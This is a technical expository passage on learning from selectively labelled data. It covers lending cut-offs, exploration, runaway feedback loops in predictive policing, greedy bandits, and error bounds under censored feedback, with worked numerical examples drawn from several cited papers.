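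The theorem requires labels for everybody. Valdrighi and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong without them, even when the population doesn't react. Each applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%, and every applicant would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and θ can be anything from 0 to some limit B. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

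If the lender saw every label, its average loss would be

0.9·ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1·ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive throughout the range, so the best choice is θ = 0. That model predicts 50% for everyone and accepts them all. But a lender that starts with any θ above zero accepts only the applicants with x = 1. Its loss on them is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B. The new model accepts the same people as before, so θ stays at B, where the error is as large as the parameter space allows.

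With B = 5, the average loss is 0.007 among accepted applicants and 4.5 among all applicants, compared with 0.69 for the right answer. The lender sees only the loss among accepted applicants, which looks excellent.

The example depends on a rigid model, which has no intercept and allows only positive values of θ, so it cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. The example therefore proves that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed to work in general, but it gives little indication of how often lenders should expect a failure this large.

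### Planning for the worst among rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a repair that uses the features of rejected applicants. They assume that the lender can state limits l(x) and u(x) between which each rejected applicant's repayment probability must lie. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay, ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant would default, and Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. The expected loss is ℓ₀ + P(y = 1 | x)·Δ. This is a straight line in the unknown probability, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The repair replaces that maximum with a smooth function lying slightly above it:

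ℓ₀ + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

The lender then minimises the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus this worst-case loss on rejected ones.

If the lender knows nothing, the limits are 0 and 1. For cross-entropy with this kind of model, the worst-case loss then equals ℓ₀ + ℓ₁. This is equivalent to entering each rejected applicant in the data twice, once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, which pulls the prediction towards 50%. In the two-point example, retraining now gives θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105, instead of B. That is much closer to the correct value of zero. However, the prediction for applicants with x = −1 is 47.4%, just under the cut-off, so the lender still rejects 90% of a population that would repay in full.

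Valdrighi and colleagues bound the distance between the repaired update and the fully informed update G(θ). For cross-entropy with a linear score, it is at most

(M/γ)·E[(1 − a)·(u(x) − l(x))],

where M is the greatest length of a feature vector and a is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The error grows with the share of applicants the lender rejects and with the width of their intervals. If κ is the largest such error in any round, the distance to the stable model after each round is at most η times the old distance plus κ. In the long run it is therefore at most κ/(1 − η), which is 2κ when η = 0.5 and 10κ when η = 0.9. The repaired procedure may keep moving within that range, since the paper does not prove that it settles down.

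To narrow the intervals, the lender can assume that repayment probability changes by at most L per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If L is 0.15 and borrowers one unit away from a rejected applicant repay at 80%, the applicant's repayment probability is between 65% and 95%. The interval widens by 2L for each further unit of distance until one end reaches 0 or 1.

The paper tests this in a simulated lending market built from American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people apply, and the lender accepts those with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. Credit scores then rise or fall in response to the model, and the lender incurs a penalty if average predicted scores differ between Black and white applicants. By the end, the average interval for rejected applicants was only 0.08 wide. The repaired model finished at a distance of 0.212 from the stable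 model, closer than any other method tested without the missing labels, including retraining on accepted cases alone.

That result used the correct value of L, 0.15. Overstating L by half widened the intervals and raised the distance from the stable model to 0.282. An estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants put L at 0.287, almost twice the true value, and raised the distance to 0.363. The average loss hardly changed in either case, so in this market wide intervals distorted the model's coefficients without making its predictions much worse. Understating L by half reduced the distance to 0.159, but a lender could then no longer be sure that its intervals contain the truth.

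A lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn L from its own loans, because two repayment curves can be identical above the cut-off and differ below it. To estimate L, the lender needs outside knowledge or has to accept some applicants at random. The repair reduces the need for exploration by adding an assumption, but testing that assumption on data requires exploration.

### Why strict cut-offs get stuck

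Kilbertus and colleagues argue that lenders should stop using strict cut-offs while they are still learning. They simulate a new bank that can see applicants' credit scores but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. The bank needs 70% of its loans repaid. It starts with a cut-off score, fits a logistic regression to the resulting repayment records, and then lends to anyone whose predicted repayment probability exceeds 70%. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, led to nearly worthless lending rules however much data the bank collected. Some lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal rules.

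The paper also proves two general results. First, suppose the initial rule rejects a profitable group. Two new rules that differ only in whether they accept this group would earn the same profit on the recorded cases. A bank that chooses the rule that would have earned the most on its records may therefore choose the worse one.

The other result limits the chance that repeated retraining finds the best rule. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if it accepts no one whom the previous rule rejected. Suppose the bank starts with a rule stricter than the best one, and its update in each round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Then the chance that it has found the best rule by round T is at most the sum of the δₜ. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes errors on the training data. If the bank is so cautious that all its borrowers repay, its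 model makes no errors on their data, and such a method leaves it unchanged.

This conclusion largely follows from assuming that the bank never readmits anyone, because such a bank can't recover from being too strict. Logistic regression can extrapolate below the old cut-off and readmit people, which is how the simulated bank sometimes did well. Whether a strict cut-off becomes permanent depends on the starting point and the model.

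To keep mistakes from becoming permanent, Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The bank can then estimate the profit of any other rule by inverse-probability weighting. It can also get as close as it likes to the best possible profit by accepting everyone the best rule would accept and a small fraction of the rest. It could choose that fraction by lottery or by a fixed practice of accepting every nth applicant.

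One of their rules avoids turning away good applicants at random. It accepts everyone who scores at or above the cut-off of zero, and accepts an applicant with a negative score s with probability σ(s). This probability is 27% at a score of −1, 4.7% at −3 and 0.7% at −5, so the bank explores most among applicants just below the cut-off.

In one simulated population, profitable applicants fell into two separate ranges of the score. Strict rules settled on a cut-off that excluded the lower range, while randomised rules eventually reached the best single cut-off. Another test used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the label was rearrest within two years. The strict rule did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the randomised rules had overtaken it in total utility, even counting their losses from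 exploration. This test treated the records as a complete population, though the researchers acknowledge that the records probably had selective labels too.

### Runaway feedback in policing

Police departments face a similar problem when they use recorded crime to decide where to patrol, because officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A, and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

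If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With larger starting counts, the long-run share tends to stay close to the starting share. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents in the paper's data had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first area would still get about 62% of patrols in the long run, almost certainly between 57% and 67%.

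Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. If officers discover crime on a fraction λ_A of visits to A and λ_B of visits to B, the odds that the next recorded crime is in A are

(n_A/n_B)·(λ_A/λ_B).

The correct odds are λ_A/λ_B. The extra factor n_A/n_B appears because past records determine where officers go. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100% with probability one.

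This limit can take a very long time to reach. If we treat the counts as growing smoothly, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's. If the counts start equal, B gets 90% of patrols only after its count has grown by a factor of 9¹¹, about 31 billion. For areas this similar, the starting counts matter far more in practice than the eventual limit. Patrols concentrate faster when old records are forgotten. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas for 1,000 days, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Patrols moved towards the first area until it got nearly all of them, although estimated drug use there justified only 56.7%.

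Without forgetting, patrols never stop visiting either area altogether. The department has misread its data, and it could correct the mistake by dividing the crimes it discovers in each area by the number of visits there. With forgetting, the last ball of one colour can disappear, and officers then never return to that area. This is incomplete learning in the strict sense, because the department no longer collects the data it would need to correct its mistake.

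Ensign and colleagues also consider crimes that residents report, which the department learns about wherever its officers are. If the department gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, their formula puts the first Oakland area's share at about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence against that.

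Their remedy is to discard some of the records of discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department keeps records of only 10% of the crimes it discovers there and 90% of those it discovers in B. In general, if A gets a share s of patrols, new records arrive at rates s·λ_A·(1 − s) and (1 − s)·λ_B·s, whose ratio is the correct λ_A/λ_B. When the researchers filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing system, this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise.

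### When greedy choice succeeds

Some problems need no deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) identify exactly which ones for a broad class of bandit problems in which the decision-maker knows a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The answer depends on whether the problem has what they call a decoy, a false reward function that gives the correct payoff for its own best action, even though a different action is actually best. A decision-maker who believes the decoy takes that action, gets the payoff it expected, and never has reason to revise its belief.

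If the true reward function has a decoy, then for some initial data greedy choice has a positive probability of getting stuck on it, and expected regret grows in proportion to time. If there is no decoy, the expected regret of greedy choice grows only logarithmically with time, whatever the initial data.

The lender's two mistakes differ because only one involves a decoy, which is a false belief that leads to the wrong action but correctly predicts what that action pays. Suppose lending to a group really earns 0.2 per loan, but the lender believes it loses 0.2. The lender rejects the group, expecting to earn zero, and does earn zero, so the result doesn't contradict the false belief. Now suppose lending really loses 0.2. The only wrong action is to lend, and a lender that learns the true payoff of lending knows at once that rejecting is better, so there is no decoy and the lender corrects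 itself.

Greedy choice can do better when the outcomes of accepted candidates also carry information about rejected ones, but Slivkins and colleagues find that this depends on the assumed link between the two. If rewards are linear in the candidates' features and those features vary enough, there are no decoys, because the observed outcomes determine every coefficient. Decoys can reappear if the features vary in too few directions. They are also common if the decision-maker assumes only that similar candidates have similar outcomes, as in the rule that Valdrighi and colleagues use to narrow their intervals, because the data then can't rule out that outcomes get steadily worse with distance from the accepted candidates. Slivkins and colleagues' lower bounds on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small, so a problem with a decoy may still turn out well most of the time.

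Bastani and colleagues give a condition for enough variety, which they call covariate diversity. For every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ·1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must be at least some fixed λ₀ > 0. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} picks out the candidates on one side of a boundary through the origin. Whichever side the current model selects, its candidates must vary in every direction. A single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 satisfies this with λ₀ = 1/6.

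Under this condition, with two actions and linear rewards, greedy choice learns without deliberate exploration. Each action gets at least a fixed share of candidates, whatever the current estimates are. The smallest eigenvalue of each action's data, λmin, then grows in proportion to time with high probability, much faster than the logarithmic growth that Lai and Wei required. The estimates converge, and if few candidates lie very close to the boundary between the two actions, expected regret grows only logarithmically. Goldenshluger and Zeevi had already proved that no method can make regret grow more slowly in this setting.

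The condition fails if the model has an intercept, as most lending models do. An intercept is a feature equal to 1 for every applicant, so the model can assign all of them a negative expected profit. The lender then rejects everyone and learns nothing more. Even when the condition holds, the lender's conclusions about rejected applicants depend on the linear model being correct, and it was not correct in the earlier example with three income levels.

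Bastani and colleagues show that greedy choice succeeds with some probability even without variety. Their lower bound on that probability rises with the number of initial random observations and falls as outcomes become noisier. They also cite a large comparison by Bietti and co-authors, in which greedy choice had lower regret than many bandit methods on more than 400 of 524 datasets. Slivkins and colleagues call the results of such experiments mixed, with some settings confirming the need for exploration.

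A decision-maker may not know in advance whether its candidates are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues propose a method for this case called Greedy-First, which starts by choosing greedily. After t₀ rounds, it checks in every round t whether λmin for each action is at least λ₀t/4. If λmin is lower for any action, the method switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. The check uses only the features of the candidates who received each action, so a lender could run it without waiting for borrowers to repay.

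## Error bounds when everyone below a cut-off goes unobserved

A lender with a strict cut-off may still hold some labels from below it, perhaps from an early period when it picked borrowers by lottery. Its records on high scorers keep growing, but those old cases remain its only evidence about low scorers. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) works out how far the new data can reduce the error for the whole population. It derives a bound with two terms, one of which does not shrink as the new data accumulate.

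### Bounding a whole distribution at once

The lender gives each applicant a single score x and accepts those who score at or above a cut-off τ. Earlier sections dealt with the probability that an applicant with a given score repays. Yang and colleagues instead study how scores are distributed among repayers and, separately, among defaulters. For repayers, let the cumulative distribution function F(x) be the share who score x or less. The two distributions and the overall repayment rate together determine the error rate of every possible cut-off.

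With n repayers drawn i.i.d., the natural estimate Fₙ(x) is the share of the sample that scores x or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate at one score chosen in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest error at any score:

P(sup |F(x) − Fₙ(x)| ≥ η) ≤ 2·exp(−2nη²).

Here sup means the largest value over all x, and η is the tolerance. The three statisticians proved the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that 2 is enough. The right-hand side is the same as Hoeffding's, so the bound covers every score without widening the margin. With 1,000 repayers, the earlier 95% margin of 4.3 points holds for the whole curve at once.

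### Splitting the scores at the cut-off

Suppose m of the n initial repayers score below the cut-off, and the lender then collects k more repayers, all from above it. The combined sample is skewed toward higher scores, but the m cases below the cut-off are still i.i.d. draws from the repayers below, and the n − m + k cases above it are i.i.d. draws from the repayers above. The inequality therefore applies to each set.

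To put the two parts together, let α = F(τ) be the true share of repayers below the cut-off. Let G be the distribution of scores among those below, and K the distribution among those above. Then

F(x) = α·G(x) below the cut-off, and
F(x) = α + (1 − α)·K(x) above it.

The estimate F̂ has the same form, with the sample distributions Ĝ and K̂ in place of G and K, and m/n in place of α.

F̂ reweights the pooled data so that the share of repayers below the cut-off matches the initial sample. The proof shows this, although the paper's notation and its description of the theorem suggest that F̂ is the distribution of the raw pooled data. If 500 of 1,000 initial repayers score below the cut-off and the lender adds 9,000 from above, only 5% of the pooled cases lie below. F̂ restores that share to 50% and uses the new cases only to refine the shape of the curve above the cut-off.

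The error of F̂ has two sources, the shapes of the two parts and the share m/n used to join them. Yang and colleagues show that

|F − F̂| ≤ min(α, m/n)·|G − Ĝ| + |α − m/n| below the cut-off, and
|F − F̂| ≤ min(1 − α, 1 − m/n)·|K − K̂| + 2·|α − m/n| above it.

The factor of 2 arises because an error in the share m/n both shifts the starting point of the upper part and stretches that part by the wrong amount. If m/n is too low, the upper part starts too low but rises too steeply, so the two errors partly cancel and the factor is larger than necessary. Combining them gives (α − m/n)·(1 − K̂), whose absolute value is never larger than |α − m/n|.

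Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to each part and adding the two chances of failure gives their Theorem 2:

P(sup |F − F̂| ≥ η) ≤ 2·exp(−2m(η − |α − m/n|)² / min(α, m/n)²) + 2·exp(−2(n − m + k)(η − 2|α − m/n|)² / min(1 − α, 1 − m/n)²).

The bound means something only if η is larger than 2|α − m/n|.

### The part of the error that stays

The number of new cases, k, appears only in the second exponential, which falls to zero as k grows. The first depends only on the initial sample, so it stays fixed. With 1,000 initial repayers, exactly half of them below the cut-off, a true share of one half and a tolerance of 0.02, the fixed term is 2·exp(−2·500·0.02²/0.5²) = 2e^(−1.6), or about 0.40.

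| New repayers above the cut-off | Fixed term | Shrinking term | Bound on the chance of an error of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.808 |
| 500 | 0.404 | 0.082 | 0.485 |
| 1,000 | 0.404 | 0.016 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.404 | below 0.001 | 0.404 |

The error stops falling along with its upper bound, because F̂ below the cut-off depends only on the initial 500 cases and never changes. The flat bound alone would not prove this. The figure of 0.40 is also close to the true value, since Kolmogorov's large-sample formula for the same event, with a continuous score, gives 0.400.

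When m/n matches α, the fixed term simplifies to 2·exp(−2nη²/α), so it depends heavily on how much of the population the cut-off excludes. With the same 1,000 cases and tolerance, the term is 0.08 if a quarter of repayers score below the cut-off and 0.82 if nine-tenths do. If half do, the lender would have needed 2,306 initial cases to bring the term down to 0.05.

The example assumes the best case, in which the initial share is exactly right. In more than half of all samples of 1,000, the share below the median differs from one half by at least one percentage point, and the theorem then gives no guarantee at a tolerance of two points. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, only about a fifth of samples would have no guarantee. The lender can't check whether the guarantee applies to its own sample, because α depends on labels it doesn't have.

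Labels that go missing at random do less lasting harm. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies labels that arrive after a random delay and are lost if they miss a deadline. If the delay has nothing to do with the outcome and one label in ten arrives in time, the learner needs about ten times as many cases, but collecting more still drives the error to zero. The proof that this many cases are enough assumes the learner already knows the probability of each outcome for cases whose labels never arrived.

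### Exploring in a band

To reduce the fixed term, a lender has to accept some people below the cut-off. Yang and colleagues consider exploration in a band between a lower edge b and the cut-off. The lender accepts each applicant in the band with probability ε and rejects everyone below b. They call the policy pure exploration when b is low enough that no applicant falls below it.

There are now three parts to join, and the lender can update its estimate of how repayers divide between the band and the region above. It must allow for having accepted only a fraction ε of those in the band. Suppose l of the initial cases score below b, and the lender later adds k₁ cases from the band and k₂ from above the cut-off. The estimated share of all repayers who fall in the band is

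ŝ = ((n − l)/n)·(m − l + k₁)/(n − l + k₁ + εk₂).

For example, suppose a quarter of 1,000 initial repayers score below b and another quarter score in the band. Ten thousand more repayers apply, and ε is 10%. The lender accepts about 250 from the band and 5,000 from above it. The formula gives 0.75·500/1,500 = 25%, the correct share. Without the ε in front of k₂, it would give 6%.

The bound, their Theorem 3, has one exponential for each part:

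2·exp(−2l(η − e₁)² / min(β, l/n)²)
+ 2·exp(−2(m − l + k₁)(η − e₁ − e₂)² / min(α − β, ŝ)²)
+ 2·exp(−2(n − m + k₂)(η − 2e₃)² / min(1 − α, 1 − l/n − ŝ)²).

β = F(b) is the true share below the band. The remaining symbols are errors in the estimated shares: e₁ = |β − l/n| for the region below the band, e₂ = |α − β − ŝ| for the band itself, and e₃ = |α − l/n − ŝ| for everything below the cut-off. The exponentials for the band and the region above shrink as data arrive, provided that η exceeds the errors subtracted from it. The one for the region below b stays fixed, and it disappears only under pure exploration.

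Yang and colleagues compared the bounds with and without exploration in a simulation. They drew 8,000 initial scores from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 3, followed by 40,000 new arrivals. The cut-off was 8, the lower edge of the band was 6 and the tolerance was 0.015. Averaged over five runs, the bound with exploration was worse until the lender accepted about 10% of arrivals in the band. At about 20%, it was nearly as good as if the lender had accepted everyone in the band.

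When ε is zero, Theorems 2 and 3 describe the same estimate from the same data, so the actual error is identical even where the second bound is larger. A larger bound when exploring with 5% of the band therefore doesn't mean that exploring makes the estimate worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger bound to the added shares and to summing over three parts instead of two. The sum can't be the main reason, because if all the estimated shares had been exactly right, the three-part bound with no exploration would have been about 0.0001, against 0.0066 for the two-part bound. The 10% threshold therefore depends on how far the estimated shares were off. Any positive ε improves the estimate of how repayers divide between the band and the region above. If N initial cases and T later arrivals score above b, the variance of that estimate is at most about what N + εT fully observed cases would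 give.

### Paying for the band

Exploration also costs money, and Yang and colleagues propose choosing b and ε to maximise the improvement in the bound minus a cost,

C = ε·∫ e^((τ − x)/c)·f₀(x) dx,

where the integral runs over the band, f₀ is the density of defaulters' scores and c sets how fast losses grow as scores fall. With c = 5, a defaulter at the bottom of the simulated band costs about 1.5 times as much as one at the cut-off. With the lower edge kept at 6, the best acceptance rate was 11.75%, just above the level at which the bound starts to improve.

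That figure means little outside the example. The objective subtracts a cost from a probability, so the answer depends on the units the lender uses to measure losses. A lender would first have to decide how much a lower chance of a two-point error is worth. Also, the benefit is an improvement in a bound, and the estimate may not improve by the same amount.

A lender can save money by dividing the band into several strips and accepting fewer people in the lower ones, where defaults cost most. Each extra strip adds another share to estimate, which loosens the bound.

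### From distributions to classification errors

A cut-off makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects repayers who score below it and accepts defaulters who score above it. If p₁ and p₀ are the population shares of repayers and defaulters, and F₁ and F₀ are their score distributions, its error rate is

R(τ) = p₁·F₁(τ) + p₀·(1 − F₀(τ)).

The lender's estimate, R̂, replaces each quantity with its sample version. With n₁ repayers and n₀ defaulters among n initial cases, Theorem 4 bounds the difference for the cut-off with the lowest estimated error:

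|R − R̂| ≤ 3·|p₀ − n₀/n| + Σ min(p_y, n_y/n)·sup |F_y − F̂_y|,

where the sum covers both labels. If the lender knows p₀ and both curves are within two points of the truth, its estimated error rate is also within two points. The proof covers all cut-offs at once, so the learning error is again at most twice the bound.

The theorem's bound also includes a second error, which new loans don't reduce. The overall default rate p₀ includes people below the cut-off, so the lender must estimate it from the initial sample. With 2,000 initial cases, the 95% margin for p₀ is 3.0 points, which the bound multiplies by 3, adding 9.1 points. Much of this is slack, because if the lender uses the sample shares n_y/n as weights throughout, errors in the two shares partly offset each other and the 3 can be replaced by 1.

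Yang and colleagues tested four older error bounds on simulated data from a strict cut-off. They started with 50 defaulters and 50 repayers, with scores drawn from normal distributions centred on 9 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. They chose the cut-off that made the fewest errors on these cases, then let 50,000 more people apply. With a cut-off near 9.5, only about 15 of the initial repayers would lie below it, and no later applicant would add to them. Three of the four bounds fell below the model's true error. The fourth, a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound, was very loose at this sample size but would eventually fall below the true error too. The older theorems remain valid for the i.i.d. data they assume, but the bounds can fail when an analyst counts every new loan as evidence about the whole population.

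Another experiment used the Adult census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Yang and colleagues reduced the features to one score and started with 1,000 cases. A further 45,000 people then arrived, and in one version the researchers updated the cut-off after every 5,000. The bound contained the true error with or without these updates, and was tighter with them. But the proof covers only a fixed cut-off, and in these runs the lender explored with a probability of 50% or 100%, far more than most lenders would accept.

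### The initial sample

The argument depends on an unbiased initial sample that includes people below the cut-off. A lender that has always used the same cut-off has no such sample (m = 0), so it estimates that nobody who repays scores below the cut-off, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for any tolerance up to 2α.

A skewed initial sample can be almost as bad. If half of all repayers score below the cut-off but an earlier rule accepted them at half the rate of the others, they make up only a third of the repayers in the initial sample. The estimated share is then wrong by about 17 percentage points, however large the sample. Yang and colleagues mention that the theorem could be extended to biased initial data but don't extend it.

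The theorem treats the cut-off as fixed, but in the paper's set-up the lender chooses it from the initial sample. If the lender picks the cut-off that best separates the repayers and defaulters in that sample, the cases on either side are no longer quite independent draws. Choosing the cut-off from other data would avoid this problem.

### Moving cut-offs

Once the lender adjusts the cut-off in response to repayments, its data are dependent as well as skewed, and the martingale bounds described earlier become relevant.

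In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) allow the cut-off and the band to move and the initial data to be biased. They track a reference point in the score distribution of defaulters, such as the median, and set the band's lower edge so that an estimated half of the defaulters in the band score below that point. If the reference point is the median and the cut-off is at the 80th percentile of defaulters, the band starts at the 20th. A reference point at the 60th percentile raises the lower edge to the 40th, which makes exploration shallower and cheaper. The lender moves the reference point if new defaulters in the band don't divide equally around it. The estimates converge under a parametric model of the scores.

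They also bound how many more wrong decisions a lender makes than one that knows the true distributions. The bound is the sum of sampling error, mistakes made while exploring, and the mismatch between the collected data and the population. One part of the mismatch is the lowest error that a single rule could achieve on the biased and unbiased data together. The lender can't calculate the bound from its own records, because this part requires labels for the people it rejects.

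Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, drop the independence assumption. Their bands hold at every score and after every observation, however each case depends on earlier ones. They estimate the average of the distributions from which the observations came. For a lender with a moving cut-off, this is the average distribution of its borrowers rather than of its applicants.

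The width of the band at a score depends on how often a new observation has landed in the gap between that score's two nearest neighbours in the earlier data. With i.i.d. continuous scores, this count grows at most like 4.3 times the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 40 after 10,000 observations. At a score with that count, the band is roughly three times as wide as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band. Observations that trend in one direction can widen it further. In the worst case, every new observation lands in the same gap, which makes the band there useless.

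Hultberg and colleagues weight the observations to match the distribution of all applicants, much as inverse-probability weighting does. The weights need no upper limit, but they must average one given the past. A strict cut-off violates both this condition and positivity, so a lender with a moving cut-off still has to explore.

### Several features

A lender that combines several features into a score with a fixed formula can apply the original theorem to that score. This becomes difficult when retraining changes the formula, because the boundary between accepted and rejected applicants then rotates as well as shifts.

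In an appendix, Yang and colleagues extend the bound to two features with a straight boundary, changing the 2 in front of each exponential to 4. To handle the region above the boundary, they slide a line parallel to the boundary across the data and count the cases below the line. They then assume that the largest error in these counts is at least as large as the error in the joint distribution of the two features, which is not always true. Suppose half of all applicants have features (2, 0), the other half have (0, 2), and the lender decides based on the sum. A sample with 60% of the first type and 40% of the second matches the distribution of the sum exactly, because every applicant's sum is 2, but its joint distribution is off by ten percentage points.

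Hultberg and colleagues give valid bands for the joint distribution of several features. These bands bound the share of cases in which every feature is below some chosen level. A linear classifier divides applicants along a slanted boundary, so bounding its error rate needs a further argument. Valdrighi and colleagues cover several features and a retrained threshold model, but their guarantees assume that the lender knows the population of accepted applicants exactly. They leave bounds for finite samples open.

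## Conditions under which a classifier trained on its own selections converges

The bounds for a fixed cut-off apply to a lender that ranks applicants on a single score. A model with several features, refitted after every round of decisions, requires a different argument. *Learning to cover*, by Jacquillat and Li, gives one for a firm that opens sites, such as shops or clinics, and learns from which ones succeed. It compares the firm's model with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which the firm would use if it knew every site's true chance of success. Under certain conditions, the failure rate among the sites the model approves exceeds the rate under that classifier by an amount that shrinks, at best, at close to 1/√n, where n is the number of sites opened so far.

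### Opening sites in rounds

Site i has features xᵢ and succeeds with probability f_θ(xᵢ). The firm knows the function f but not the parameter θ. The firm works in a fixed number of rounds.

1. The firm estimates θ from the outcomes of the N sites it has opened so far.
2. It lists every site whose estimated chance of success exceeds a cut-off τ, and adds a small exploration set of sites that the model would reject.
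3. It draws sites at random from those on the list that it hasn't opened yet, and opens them.
4. It records which ones succeed.

Opening a site corresponds to accepting a candidate, and the firm cannot undo it. Step 1 computes the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed outcomes most probable. This θ maximises the product of f_θ(xᵢ) over the successful sites times the product of 1 − f_θ(xᵢ) over the failed ones.

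The random draw in step 3 keeps the opened sites representative of the list. It also means that facts missing from the features can't influence which listed sites the firm opens, so those facts add noise to the outcomes without biasing them.

Suppose a quarter of the sites are in cities and succeed 90% of the time, a quarter are suburban and succeed 70% of the time, and half are rural and succeed 30% of the time. The cut-off is 50%, and the model estimates a separate success rate for each category, so θ consists of three numbers. The Bayes-optimal classifier approves the city and suburban sites, and 20% of those fail.

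### The conditions

The pool of candidates must be much larger than the number of successful sites the firm wants, because otherwise the firm's own openings change the mix of sites that remain. Suppose there are only 2,000 sites, 500 of them in cities and 500 in suburbs, and an early model approves only city sites. The firm opens 450 of these before it discovers that suburban sites are also worth opening. The model is now correct, but the approved sites left to open are 50 in cities and 500 in suburbs, and 28% of them would fail instead of 20%. The proof requires the ratio of the target m to the pool size to shrink about as fast as 1/√N. Since N is at most proportional to m, a pool that grows like m^(3/2) is large enough. For a target of 10,000, that is a pool of about a million sites. A fixed share of the pool must also have a success probability above the cut-off, so that good sites don't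 run out.

The true success probabilities must equal f_θ for some value of θ. A model with a separate rate for each category always meets this condition, but a straight line does not if success rates follow a curve, as in the earlier example with three income levels.

The listed sites must vary enough to identify θ. To express this, Jacquillat and Li use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the outcomes distinguish one value of θ from another:

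Iₜ = average over the list of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ / (f(xᵢ)·(1 − f(xᵢ))).

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the success probability with respect to θ. The matrix must be positive definite in every round, meaning that any small change in θ would alter the predicted outcomes of some listed sites.

The example with three categories shows how this can fail. If the list contains only city sites, the matrix has one positive entry, 1/(0.9·0.1) = 11.1, and zeros everywhere else. The suburban and rural rates do not appear in the likelihood, so any values for them fit equally well. A few suburban and rural sites in the exploration set make all three diagonal entries positive.

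The list depends on the current model, and therefore on chance outcomes in earlier rounds. Requiring variety in every round thus restricts the firm's decisions as well as the population of sites. The condition rules out incomplete learning by assumption. For example, a firm violates it if it stops opening suburban sites after a few early failures and has no exploration set.

The exploration set's share of all sites must also shrink, to at most K/√N for some constant K. With K = 1 and N = 10,000 sites opened, that is 1%. If the set stayed at 5% of all sites and contained only rural sites, the failure rate on the list would settle at 24.5% instead of 20%, however well the firm knew the three rates.

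Finally, few sites may have success probabilities close to the cut-off. The margin condition, a standard assumption in learning theory, requires that

P(|f_θ(x) − τ| ≤ ν) ≤ C·ν^α

for every ν > 0, where C and α are positive constants. A larger α means fewer sites near the cut-off. Suppose a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the cut-off is 50%. If the success probability is 1/2 + x/2, it crosses the cut-off at a steady slope. Then 2% of sites lie within one point of the cut-off, and this share is proportional to ν, so α = 1. If the probability is instead 1/2 + x·|x|/2, the curve is flat where it crosses the cut-off. Now 14% of sites lie within one point, and the share is proportional to √ν, so α = 1/2.

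No positive α works if a whole category's success rate equals the cut-off. Suppose rural sites succeed 50% of the time instead of 30%. However much data the model has, its estimate for them may fall just above or just below 50%. If the estimate is above 50%, the model approves every site and 35% of them fail, compared with 20% when it approves only the other two categories.

### What approved sites reveal about rejected ones

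Outcomes at city sites can inform predictions for rural sites if the same parameters θ apply to every site. Outcomes at the approved sites then determine θ, which determines the probabilities at the rejected ones. If the model instead has separate rates for city and rural sites, city outcomes provide no information about the rural rate.

The lender in the earlier example has borrowers at income levels 1 and 2, who repay at rates of 80% and 90%. Logistic regression assumes that the odds of repayment change by the same factor from each level to the next. The odds are 4 to 1 at level 1 and 9 to 1 at level 2, a factor of 9/4. The lender can therefore estimate the odds at level 0 as 4/(9/4) = 16/9, a repayment rate of 64%, without making any loans at that level.

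The figure depends entirely on the assumed model family. The earlier straight line predicts 70% instead, and more loans at levels 1 and 2 can't show which model is right. A lender that breaks even at 67% would accept applicants at level 0 if it used the straight line, but reject them if it used the logistic model.

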